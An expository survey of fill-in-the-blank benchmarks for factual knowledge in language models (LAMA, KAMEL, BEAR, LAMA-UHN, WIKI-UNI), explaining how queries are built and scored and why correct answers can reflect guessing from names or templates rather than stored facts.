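# Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge in language models and how far they can be trusted

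## Facts, templates and what a fill-in-the-blank query asks

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. It picks up many facts about the world in training, because facts such as Dante's birthplace help it predict words. Fill-in-the-blank tests are meant to measure how much it has picked up. A researcher takes a fact from a database, writes it as a sentence with a word missing ("Dante was born in ____"), and checks whether the model ranks the correct word, "Florence", first. If it does, the researcher counts the fact as known.

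Sentences of this kind are called cloze queries. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method, traces the format to a 1953 paper by Taylor. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a benchmark for language models called LAMA, and much of the later work uses or criticizes that benchmark. The method is easy to run and gives a single number, but several quite different things can produce the same number.

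### From database entry to sentence

Most of the facts come from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and that the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has hosted since 2012. A simple Wikidata statement can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Every item and every relation has its own identifier (place of birth is P19), which distinguishes items that share a name, such as Elvis Presley the singer and an album called "Elvis Presley". To get Barack Obama's birthplace, one sends the query `SELECT ?y WHERE {wd:Q76 wdt:P19 ?y}`, where Q76 stands for Obama, and the database returns whatever birthplace it has recorded, or nothing if it has none.

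A language model takes text instead of identifiers, so the researcher has to turn the triple into a sentence. They write a template for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", where [X] is a slot for the subject and [Y] is a gap for the object. Putting "Dante" in the slot gives the cloze query "Dante was born in ____", and the same template works for everyone else in the test. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a cloze query, unlike a database query, is not guaranteed to succeed.

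Turning a fact into a fill-in-the-blank sentence loses some information, including the identifier that specifies which entity a name refers to. When Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, gave GPT-3 the words "Turing was a famous", the continuations included "mathematician" but also "computer" and "code", so the model had confused the man with the Turing machine. The sentence also has room for only one answer, which works for Dante's birthplace but less well for the occupation of Marie Curie, who was both a physicist and a chemist.

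### How a model fills the gap

Language models work on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary, rather than on words. A common word is often a single token, but the model's tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces, and different models split them in different places. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of "Togo" in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. The version that ignores capital letters has a single token for the country, while the version that keeps them has two, "To" and "go". Only the first version can therefore fill a one-token blank with "Togo".

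BERT is a masked language model. Its training consists largely of hiding tokens in running text, at a rate that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as 15 percent, and predicting them from the text on both sides. A cloze query is thus close to a repeat of BERT's training task. Causal language models, the family that includes GPT and Llama, use only the text to the left and predict the next token. Multiplying these predictions together gives a probability for a whole text:

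$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The last step is much the same in both families. As text passes through the network, each layer computes a vector for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller standard BERT) that depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token itself. At the top, the model multiplies one hidden state $h$ by a learned matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, which gives a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

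$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

BERT takes $h$ from the position of the hidden token, while a causal model takes it from the token just before the gap, which in the Dante example is "in".

With the gap at the end of the sentence, either kind of model can answer. A gap in the middle ("Barack Obama is a ____ by profession") is awkward for a causal model, because the words after the gap come too late to influence the prediction, and Jiang and colleagues kept to masked models for this reason. Wiland and colleagues get round the problem by writing out the whole sentence once for each answer on a list and comparing the log-probabilities of the sentences. In their example "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, against −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. (Log-probabilities are negative, so the one closest to zero wins.)

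For Dante and BERT, then, the procedure goes like this. The researcher takes the triple (Dante, born-in, Florence), puts "Dante" into the template, hides the object and runs the model on the result. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher keeps only the tokens in the candidate set $V$, the list of possible answers, and takes the most probable one:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o'\in V}P(o'\mid t_r(s))$$

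Here $t_r(s)$ is the template for relation $r$ with subject $s$ filled in. If $\hat{o}$ is "Florence", the model passes.

Petroni and colleagues print such a ranking for another native of Florence, the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. The larger standard BERT scored Rome and Florence both at −1.8, followed by Naples at −1.9, Milan at −2.4 and Bologna at −2.5. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave Rome and Florence a probability of about 17 percent each. Rome ranks first by a margin too small to show in the rounded scores, so the test counts this as a fact the model does not know. It is hard to be confident in that verdict when Florence is so close to first. But all five answers are Italian cities, and a model could guess an Italian city just because Conti's name sounds Italian.

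### Knowing a fact, by definition

Petroni and colleagues defined a pretrained model as knowing a fact if it can correctly predict the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. This definition concerns only the model's behaviour, not where in the network the fact might be stored. The 2024 survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* still uses a similar test, in which a model has a piece of knowledge if it correctly completes a sentence that lacks the key word.

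In 2019, researchers hoped that querying a language model could replace the two established ways of building a database of facts. One was to enter the facts by hand, under a schema that fixed in advance which relations the database would have. The other was to extract them from text with a chain of programs that found the names, worked out which mentions referred to the same thing, matched each mention to a database item and classified the relations between them. Such programs often need labelled examples, and a mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. A language model learns from raw text without a schema, and people can query it about any relation they can put into words. Razniewski and colleagues found, for instance, that GPT-3 could complete "Turing worked with" with the names of his actual colleagues, although the major databases lack that relation.

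They nevertheless concluded that a model cannot broadly replace a database, partly because one can list the contents of a database but not what a model has learned. One also cannot look up whether a model contains a particular fact, because it gives a probability to everything. GPT-3 correctly gave London as Turing's birthplace, with a probability of 83 percent. It also completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington" at 21 percent, though Turing never married and Wikidata explicitly records that he had no spouse. A test based on a model's output therefore has to pose a query, and the model will return an answer whether or not a fact supports it.

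### The lower-bound reading

Petroni and colleagues knew that the choice of template mattered, and for some relations they found wordings that did better than their own and others that did worse. They therefore treated their scores as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge, since a better query could only reveal more. They compared this to measuring the accuracy of a traditional database, where researchers also have only one way to ask about a relation, by its identifier. If the identifier is works-For and somebody asks for is-working-for, the database scores zero even if it contains the right employers.

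Jiang and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of language models. A model may have learned Obama's birthplace from a sentence such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", and a query built on "was born in" may then be a poor way to retrieve it. In their example, the query "DirectX is developed by ____" led BERT to rank Intel first (−1.06) and the correct answer, Microsoft, second (−2.21). Microsoft came first with "____ released the DirectX" and also with "DirectX is created by ____", where it scored −2.23 against −2.30 for Intel. Someone who tried only the first wording would have concluded that BERT had not learned the fact.

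The database analogy is a good argument for only one of the two assumptions behind the lower-bound reading, that a wrong answer may mean only that the query was poor. It doesn't support the other assumption, that a correct answer comes from the stored fact. That is obvious for a database, which returns nothing when queried under the wrong name, but it could be false for a model, which always returns something and is sometimes right by luck.

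A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that a model has stored 40 facts out of 100, that the template brings out 25 of these, and that the model guesses 20 of the remaining 60 correctly. The score is 45, which is more than the model has stored. In general,

$$\text{score}=\text{stored}-\text{missed}+\text{guessed},$$

where "missed" counts the stored facts that the template fails to bring out. The score is a lower bound on what the model has stored only so long as the correct guesses do not outnumber the misses, and nothing in the test itself reveals either number.

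Petroni and colleagues themselves warn that BERT might have got its correct answers from which names tend to appear near each other in text. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* later asked whether the lower-bound reading is sound. They were concerned about queries that researchers tune on a separate set of facts. They found that facts of the same relation follow patterns that one can learn without knowing the individual fact. This contradicts the assumption that makes such tuning seem harmless, which is that facts about different people are independent, so that learning Dante was born in Florence tells one nothing about where John Donne was born.

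The assumption about poor queries has a different weakness. A researcher can always blame a failure on bad wording and keep looking for a better one. As Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge*, LAMA's protocol needs only one successful wording to say that a model knows a fact. Trying more wordings therefore reduces misses but also produces more lucky hits. In the Conti example, Rome and Florence are nearly tied, so a small change of wording could easily put Florence on top. A researcher who tries ten wordings and keeps the best has a decent chance of a hit even if the model has no information about Conti in particular.

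### Stored, retrievable or guessed

A correct answer could mean that the model has stored the fact, that it can retrieve the fact from this particular wording, or merely that it guessed well. These don't always occur together, and recent work has better tools for distinguishing them than the 2019 definition did.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storage from retrieval by asking for different amounts of success. They sample eight answers to each query $q$ and compute $g(q)$, the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark as correct or incorrect. A model encodes a fact $f$ if it does better than half on at least one query from a set $E_f$ that imitates the training text. One such query is the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the object. The other keeps the passage but replaces its final sentence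 with a question. A model knows the fact if it does better than half on every question in a second set $Q_f$, which has two wordings that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q\in E_f,\ g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail to answer which band played its first gig there. If it can also reproduce the fact in the original passage, then under these definitions it encodes the fact but does not know it.

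A single LAMA-style template is usually not the passage from which the model learned the fact, so a failure does not show that the fact is missing. Because the template is only one wording, a correct answer also does not show that the model could answer under another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls facts that a model produces under every wording prompt-agnostic, and facts that it holds but produces only under some wordings prompt-sensitive. One template cannot distinguish the two. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several lines of work, some on recent models, which find that models hold more facts than they produce, so the problem is not limited to BERT's generation.

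Guessing is harder to rule out through a definition. When Calderon and colleagues test for encoding, they switch off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering, because a model might work out the right answer from other facts. They also tried to choose facts that the passage does not give away. These precautions are sensible, but a hundred or so words about the subject still narrow the possible answers, and some guessable facts probably remained in the test.

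Fierro and colleagues compare the LAMA definition of knowledge with five philosophical accounts. Sartwell and Nozick both deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Nozick because it has no justification. In the definition that Fierro and colleagues build from Sartwell's notion of belief, a model believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. They ask, for example, whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. LAMA-style tests take the truth of the fact from the database, treat the model's top-ranked word as its belief, and check nothing else.

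Even without a definition of knowledge, requiring the answer to depend on the subject would rule out a lot of guessing. If the model would rank "Florence" first for any medieval Italian name, then the query about Dante measures how well the model guesses where medieval Italians were born.

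## How LAMA and its successors score a model's answers

A model passes a LAMA query if it ranks the correct word first, however it got there, so its score depends heavily on which facts are in the test and which words compete with the correct one. Later benchmarks make these choices differently, and a model's scores can differ widely between them. OPT-13b, a model from 2022, scores about 53 percent on LAMA, 45 percent on one successor and 18 percent on another.

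### Four sources of facts

LAMA is short for LAnguage Model Analysis. Its largest source is T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples that a program matched to Wikipedia sentences stating them. Petroni and colleagues took 34,039 facts from it, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. The program sometimes matched a triple to the wrong sentence, but T-REx's creators found it to be 97.8 percent accurate on a test set. Google-RE, a smaller collection that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, supplied 5,527 facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death.

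The other two sources cover more than facts of this kind. LAMA takes 11,458 entries, such as that ravens can fly, from ConceptNet, a database of common sense. SQuAD is a set of questions about passages of text. Petroni and colleagues picked 305 that make sense without the passage and rewrote them by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

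LAMA uses one manually written template for each T-REx and Google-RE relation. ConceptNet was built from a collection of everyday sentences, so LAMA hides the object in one of those sentences instead of using a template. Most later work uses only the T-REx part, so a "LAMA score" without further detail usually means the score on that part's 41 relations.

### From a ranking to a score

Every correct answer in LAMA is a single token. To let a model give longer answers, a researcher has to decide how many tokens to allow, how many partial answers to keep during the search, and how to compare the probability of a long name with that of a short one. Petroni and colleagues thought these choices would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure.

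Ranking the correct word first is harder for a model with a larger vocabulary. ELMo, which is slightly older than BERT, has a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens, while BERT has about 30,000. To make the ranking equally hard for every model, LAMA restricts the choices to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models shared.

Some queries have several correct answers. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ____", the expected answer was Uganda, but the larger BERT model ranked India first (−3.0) and Uganda second (−3.2). If the data also list India as a partner of Kenya, the scoring procedure removes India before ranking, so Uganda comes first. In that case, India is the expected answer in a separate query.

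The final number is the precision at $k$ (P@k), which is the share of queries on which the correct object $o$ is among the top $k$ candidates. Petroni and colleagues computed it for each relation and then averaged over relations:

$$P@k=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in F_r}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}(o)\le k]$$

Here $R$ is the set of relations, $F_r$ is the set of facts for relation $r$, and the bracket is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Because the score is an average over relations, a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

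### The 2019 results

The scores below are P@1 in percent for the larger of the two standard BERT models. A one-to-one relation, such as capital and country, pairs each subject with its own object. In a many-to-one relation, such as place of birth, many subjects share an object. In a many-to-many relation, such as sharing a border, subjects can also have several objects.

| Source | Facts | Most frequent object | Relation extraction with oracle | BERT-large |
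|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one (2 relations) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one (23) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many (16) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| Google-RE (3) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet (16) | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 17.4 |

The relation-extraction column shows how well the traditional way of building a database performed. Petroni and colleagues gave an existing extraction program the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts. If the program found the right type of relation in a sentence, an "oracle" filled in the correct subject and object, even if the program had picked out the wrong ones. BERT-large was not given these sentences, yet it came within two points of the program's score on T-REx, which was a surprising result in 2019.

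The other baseline always gives the relation's most common object in the test data, whatever the subject. It scores 22.0 percent on T-REx, ten points below BERT-large. Part of this gap comes from the two one-to-one relations, where giving the same answer every time is rarely right. Over the other 39 relations, BERT-large averages 30.1 percent and the baseline 23.1, a gap of seven points. On the many-to-many relations, the gap is only about two points. The study's four non-BERT models all scored below the baseline on T-REx.

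On Google-RE, BERT-large got 16.1 percent of birthplaces right (the relation in the Dante query) but only 1.4 percent of birth dates. On SQuAD it was far behind DrQA, a question-answering system that could look up Wikipedia articles and scored 37.5 percent. The gap was much smaller when the correct answer only had to be among the top ten, with BERT-large at 57.1 percent and DrQA at 63.5. On T-REx, too, BERT had the correct object in its top ten about 60 percent of the time, so in many of its failures at P@1 the correct object was ranked only slightly below its first answer.

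### The same probabilities, two verdicts

How much a near miss matters depends on the candidate set. One of the T-REx queries was "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ____", about a Filipino television programme, and the expected answer was "Philippines". BERT-large's top five answers, with the log-probabilities converted to percentages, were:

| Answer | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
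| Manila | −3.2 | 4.1% |
| Philippines | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| February | −3.7 | 2.5% |
| December | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| Argentina | −4.0 | 1.8% |

Over the full vocabulary Manila comes first, so the model fails. Now suppose that the candidate set contains only countries. Manila and the two months drop out, "Philippines" comes first, and the model passes. This would be true for any list of countries, because every country outside the top five scores below Argentina. With just the two countries as candidates, the model's preference even looks fairly confident:

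$$\frac{e^{-3.6}}{e^{-3.6}+e^{-4.0}}\approx 0.60$$

The second verdict is arguably fairer, because Manila is in the Philippines and "was created in" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country. But the candidate set also helps the model by ruling out February and December, which the model had scored almost as high as the correct answer.

Removing wrong answers from a candidate set can never turn a pass into a fail, so a smaller set gives the same score or a higher one. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave GPT-2-large five possible answers for each query on a set of one-to-one relations, and it chose correctly 49 percent of the time. Wiland and colleagues had tested the same model on the same relations with all 60 answers to choose from, and it scored 20 percent. Random choice would score 20 percent with five answers and under 2 percent with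 60, but that accounts for only part of the difference. The score also depends on which wrong answers are on the list. In the earlier example of the composer Conti, BERT-large would have chosen the correct answer, Florence, if the list had left out Rome.

Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025), in *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, compared the two kinds of scoring on the smaller BERT model. It scored 31.3 percent on T-REx when it filled the gap from its whole vocabulary and 40.5 percent when it chose from a list. They then trained it further on abstracts of physics papers to see how much it would forget. After the first round, the gap-filling score fell to about a quarter of its original value, while the list score fell to 72 percent of its original value.

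After five rounds, the model's top three answers to "The native language of Marie Curie is ____" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". It had picked up the style of scientific abstracts. These words are plausible after "is", but they don't show whether the model had forgotten that she spoke Polish. Ploner and colleagues concluded that gap filling may be an unreliable measure of what the model retains. I expect that having the model choose from a short list somewhat overstates what it retains, since a model that has forgotten everything still gets some answers right by luck.

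### Names, duplicates and gaps in mid-sentence

The single-token rule removes a large share of possible facts, and the share depends on the models being compared. Wiland and colleagues found that the two versions of BERT split 32 and 27 percent of the names of 194 United Nations member countries into several tokens, while RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, splits 88 percent. Adding RoBERTa to a comparison would therefore remove most countries from the test. The remaining answers also tend to be easy. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL* that a name that is a single token in several vocabularies is a very frequent word, so the places in LAMA are mostly countries and large cities, with few villages.

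Removing other correct answers from the ranking makes the test more lenient, but later papers describe the scoring differently. Wiland and colleagues and Kalo and Fichtel write that LAMA marks a correct answer as an error if it is not the expected one. For example, if the query asks for a neighbour of Germany and expects "Poland", the answer "Denmark" would be marked wrong. The procedure Petroni and colleagues describe would remove Denmark from the ranking, so the criticism applies only to correct answers missing from their data, or to later tests that skip the removal.

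An answer must match the expected spelling to count as correct. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT-large put about 74 percent of its probability on "dogs" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "dog". It was also marked wrong for giving the Australian politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labour", which the database spells "Labor". Errors like these have little to do with factual knowledge, so they make the score too low.

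Two of the models in the 2019 study read only from left to right, so they cannot use the words after a gap. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ____ position", they have to fill the gap from "Patrick Oboya plays in" alone, which could just as well be followed by a country or a league. BERT can also use the word "position". The two models' low scores (18.3 and 8.9 percent on T-REx) therefore partly reflect the test format, as well as training on about one-thirtieth as much text as BERT.

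Some relations in T-REx have answers that are heavily skewed toward one option. For queries about which continent a place is on, the correct answer is Antarctica 72 percent of the time, because Wikidata has entries for many small islands off its coast. A model can do well on this relation without knowing much about the individual islands.

### KAMEL lets the model write its answer

Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL for causal models, which by 2022 had become more popular than masked ones. It covers 234 Wikidata relations, with 200 test queries for each. Answers can be any length and average almost five tokens. Some are numbers, such as a year of birth, and a query can have up to ten correct answers.

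The model answers by writing text. Kalo and Fichtel first show it up to ten example questions about the same relation, each followed by its answers, with semicolons between the answers and a percent sign after the last one. The model then answers the real question in the same format. Kalo and Fichtel compare each answer with every name that Wikidata records for the correct object, so "USA" counts as well as "United States of America".

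Scoring a list takes two numbers. Suppose that the question is which languages Natalie Portman speaks and that the data list English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that writes "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has three correct answers out of the four it gave (a precision of 75 percent) and has found three of the five it should have given (a recall of 60 percent). The F1 score combines the two:

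$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.60}{0.75+0.60}\approx 0.67$$

OPT-13b, a causal model with 13 billion parameters, scored 17.6 percent with ten examples and 10.9 percent with one. On the 40 relations that KAMEL and LAMA share, it scored 24.0 percent on KAMEL's facts and 52.9 percent on LAMA's with the same procedure, so LAMA's facts are much easier. Accepting alternative names made a smaller difference, raising the overall score from 16.1 to 17.6 percent.

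Some relations in KAMEL still have one answer that is far more common than the rest. The model scored highest on animal breed, at 93 percent, because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of these are Thoroughbreds. It got almost no birth years right and was off by 59 years on average. The examples before the question also make the scores harder to interpret, since they show the model what typical answers look like.

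*Beyond Questions* (2026) describes a benchmark with no blanks to fill in. The model produces triples about an entity, and a second language model judges whether passages from a reference corpus support each one. Precision is the share of triples that are supported, and recall is how much of the corpus the model has covered. This avoids the problem of "dog" and "dogs", but the judge also makes mistakes, and it agreed with human ratings 83 percent of the time.

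### BEAR compares whole sentences

KAMEL's method does not work for masked models, because they do not generate text. BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues published in 2024, works for both masked and generative models because it ranks complete sentences, as in the earlier Kampala example. Each query's answer list has one correct answer and several distractors, which are wrong answers of the same type.

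For a causal model the score of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o'\in V_r}\sum_{t}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $V_r$ is the answer list for relation $r$, and $w_1,w_2,\dots$ are the tokens of the template with the subject and the answer $o'$ filled in. The answer can be several tokens long. It can also appear in the middle of the sentence, because the model also scores the words after it, and an answer that makes those words less likely gets a lower score.

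A masked model does not assign a probability to a sentence, so Wiland and colleagues use the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They hide one token at a time, record the log-probability of the correct token given the others, and add these up. If the hidden token is part of a longer word, they also hide the rest of that word. Otherwise the model could easily guess the first piece of "souvenir" from its ending, and long words would score too high.

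Wiland and colleagues tried scoring only the tokens of the answer, which needs less computation, but accuracy fell significantly. They also tried averaging the log-probabilities per token instead of summing them, which tended to do worse. Averaging can raise the score of a long word even if the word as a whole is unlikely. For example, the last piece of "souvenir" is nearly certain once a model has seen the first two, so its log-probability is close to zero and raises the average.

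The dataset has 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. In 46 of the relations, several subjects share an answer, and each possible answer is correct equally often, so always answering "Antarctica" no longer earns a high score. The other 14 are one-to-one relations with 60 answers each. Choosing answers at random would score 4.7 percent overall. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for its manufacturer, and relations that change often, such as where someone lives.

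BEAR favors well-known entities and leaves out those whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. This is probably one reason OPT-13b scores 45.4 percent on BEAR and only 17.6 percent on KAMEL, which samples its facts at random and includes many obscure places. Neither score measures the share of Wikidata that the model knows.

### BEAR scores of newer models

In 2024, Wiland and colleagues released the BEAR benchmark together with LM-PUB-QUIZ, a software package for running it. Ploner and colleagues described a fuller version of the package in 2025. It can test any suitable model from Hugging Face's public collection, break the score down by field, and repeat the test while a model is training. The method needs the probability of every token in a sentence, so it is most practical for models whose weights are public.

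The newest broad set of results comes from Kissling and colleagues, who in January 2026 added two templates per relation to the original three. The table shows some of their scores beside those of Wiland and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR, 2024 (3 templates) | BEAR, 2026 (5 templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | causal | 137M | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335M | 19.9 | 19.3 |
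| ModernBERT-large | masked | 335M | – | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | causal | 9B | – | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | causal | 12B | – | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | causal | 8B | – | 62.2 |
| Gemma-7B | causal | 7B | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | causal | 13B | 66.9 | – |

Larger models do better within each family, but newer ones do not always beat older ones. Gemma-3-12B scores more than eight points lower than the original Gemma-7B, despite being larger. This may be because Kissling and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 with extra training to follow instructions, which could make it worse at rating plain statements. None of these models has more than 13 billion parameters, so we can learn little from the table about the largest systems of 2026.

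Masked and causal models can be compared here only on accuracy. Kissling and colleagues turned the sentence scores into probabilities over the answer list and checked whether answers with, say, 80 percent probability were right 80 percent of the time. For the masked models, confidence and accuracy differed by 40 to 59 percentage points on average, against about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. They think the masked models' gap is larger mainly because the pseudo-log-likelihood is not a true sentence probability.

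The same model can also get different scores in different papers. The example run on the project's website, LM Pub Quiz, gives the smallest GPT-2 model 15.0 percent with the first template alone, compared with 13.5 percent for the average of three templates. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports 7.1 percent for GPT-2-small on BEAR, about half the score Wiland and colleagues found. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little unless both scores come from the same set-up.

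The training text also strongly affects scores. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained several small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters scored 30.4 percent on BEAR, while OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size, trained on web pages, scored 19.0 percent. BEAR takes its facts from Wikidata and favours entities with popular Wikipedia pages, so it still seems to give models trained on Wikipedia an advantage.

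Christoph and colleagues also counted how many sentences in the training text mention both the subject and the object of each fact. The models correctly answered 79 to 89 percent of the queries when there were at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26 to 33 percent of the rest. This is good evidence that BEAR scores reflect what a model has read. But the curve they fitted to the results gives about a 12 percent chance of a correct answer even when no sentence mentions both, well above the 4.7 percent for random choice. Their count misses sentences that use a pronoun for the subject, which may explain some of these answers, and the models may have guessed others from related facts.

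## Correct answers that do not depend on knowing the subject

A model can rank the correct word first without having learned the fact. Sometimes the answer can be guessed from the subject's name, and sometimes the template makes a common answer likely whatever the subject. A model may also give a word that often appeared near the subject in its training text, regardless of the query. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers isolated these shortcuts in BERT and related models by changing the facts in the test or the wording of the queries and checking whether the answers changed accordingly. A 2024 study looked for similar shortcuts in causal models.

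### Names that give the answer away

The smaller BERT model correctly completes "The native language of Jean Marais is ____" with "French". But for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose surname sounds Italian, it answers "Italian". *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists three more French-speaking actors for whom BERT answers incorrectly, giving Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The model seems to guess from the names. This often works on LAMA, because people with Italian-sounding names frequently speak Italian.

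To measure how much names help, Poerner and colleagues filtered LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE facts, deleting those whose subject has a revealing name. They called the rest LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names". One filter deletes a fact if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". It removed 12 percent of all facts and 81 percent of those about manufacturers.

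The other filter uses BERT's associations with people's names. For Jean Marais, BERT completes the query "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____" and then the same query with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers to either one, the filter deletes the fact. For relations about places and nationality, the query uses "city" or "country" instead of "language". The filter covers seven relations and removed more than half of the facts about native language, languages used and nationality.

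BERT-large's average score fell from 30.6 percent to 24.6 after the first filter and to 23.0 after both. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2. A variant of BERT replaces the subject's name with a vector for the subject, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. The remaining facts are therefore not much harder for a model without the names, which suggests that the other scores did not fall simply because those facts are harder.

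The results for individual relations show where BERT-large benefited. The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the others.

| Relation (T-REx) | Facts before | Facts after | Score before | Score after | Score on deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 87.5 | 40.8 | 99 |
| Native language | 977 | 415 | 78.2 | 58.6 | 93 |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 22.2 | 11.7 | 58 |
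| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 63 |

BERT-large got about 210 birthplaces right, and about 124 of these were among the 216 facts that the filters deleted. The filters made almost no difference for capitals.

The filters remove a fact whether or not BERT used the hint. BERT may well have learned the native language of some people who also have typically French names, but LAMA-UHN does not count those facts. The filter for people's names also keeps exactly the facts that BERT would get wrong by guessing from the name, so guessing from names now lowers a model's score. With respect to names, LAMA therefore probably overstates what BERT knows, and LAMA-UHN understates it.

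### When the template supplies the answer

Always giving a relation's most common object scores 22 percent on T-REx, so a model that favours common answers can do fairly well there. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) removes this advantage with WIKI-UNI, a dataset that has the same 41 relations but in which every answer within a relation is correct equally often.

WIKI-UNI is a set of about 70,000 facts from Wikidata in which, for each relation, every object appears equally often. It was built by grouping each relation's triples by object, deleting the groups smaller than the median size and cutting the larger ones down to it. If BERT-large were retrieving facts, its answers on WIKI-UNI should be spread out as well. All numbers in the table are percentages, averaged over relations.

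| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Queries whose correct answer is among the five most common | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Queries to which BERT-large gives one of its five most common answers | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large, P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

The correct answers were completely different in the two datasets, but BERT-large's answers were distributed in almost the same way. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between the two distributions of answers was above 0.8. On WIKI-UNI, its five most frequent answers covered 52 percent of the queries, but no five answers could be correct for more than 7.8 percent. This repetition alone made at least 44 percent of its answers wrong. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern, and its score fell from 23.7 to 13.6 percent.

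The drop in P@1 probably has a second cause. BERT may have seen less text about the subjects in WIKI-UNI and so had to guess more often. Every T-REx fact comes with a Wikipedia sentence that states it, while Cao and colleagues took the WIKI-UNI facts directly from Wikidata, which has many entries that few people write about. This explanation would still fit their view that the template determines the answer when BERT knows little about the subject.

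They tested that view by hiding the subject. BERT then receives "____ was born in ____" and predicts the second gap, with nothing but the template to go on. The result is the prompt-only distribution,

$$P(o\mid t_r(\varnothing)),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the hidden subject. If this distribution favours London, say, then BERT has a preference for London before it knows who the sentence is about.

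Even a model that knows everybody's birthplace should show some preference of this kind, because more people are born in London than in a small town. The comparison with WIKI-UNI avoids this problem, since a model that knew the facts would give each answer equally often there. For more than half of the relations, however, the correlation between BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI and the prompt-only distribution was above 0.6. Cao and colleagues also used the prompt-only distribution to argue that templates found by search score higher because they steer the model towards answers that are common in LAMA.

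### Guided guessing and its exceptions

Cao and colleagues describe BERT's behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the template provides a set of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences which one BERT picks. They conclude that masked models are not reliable sources of facts.

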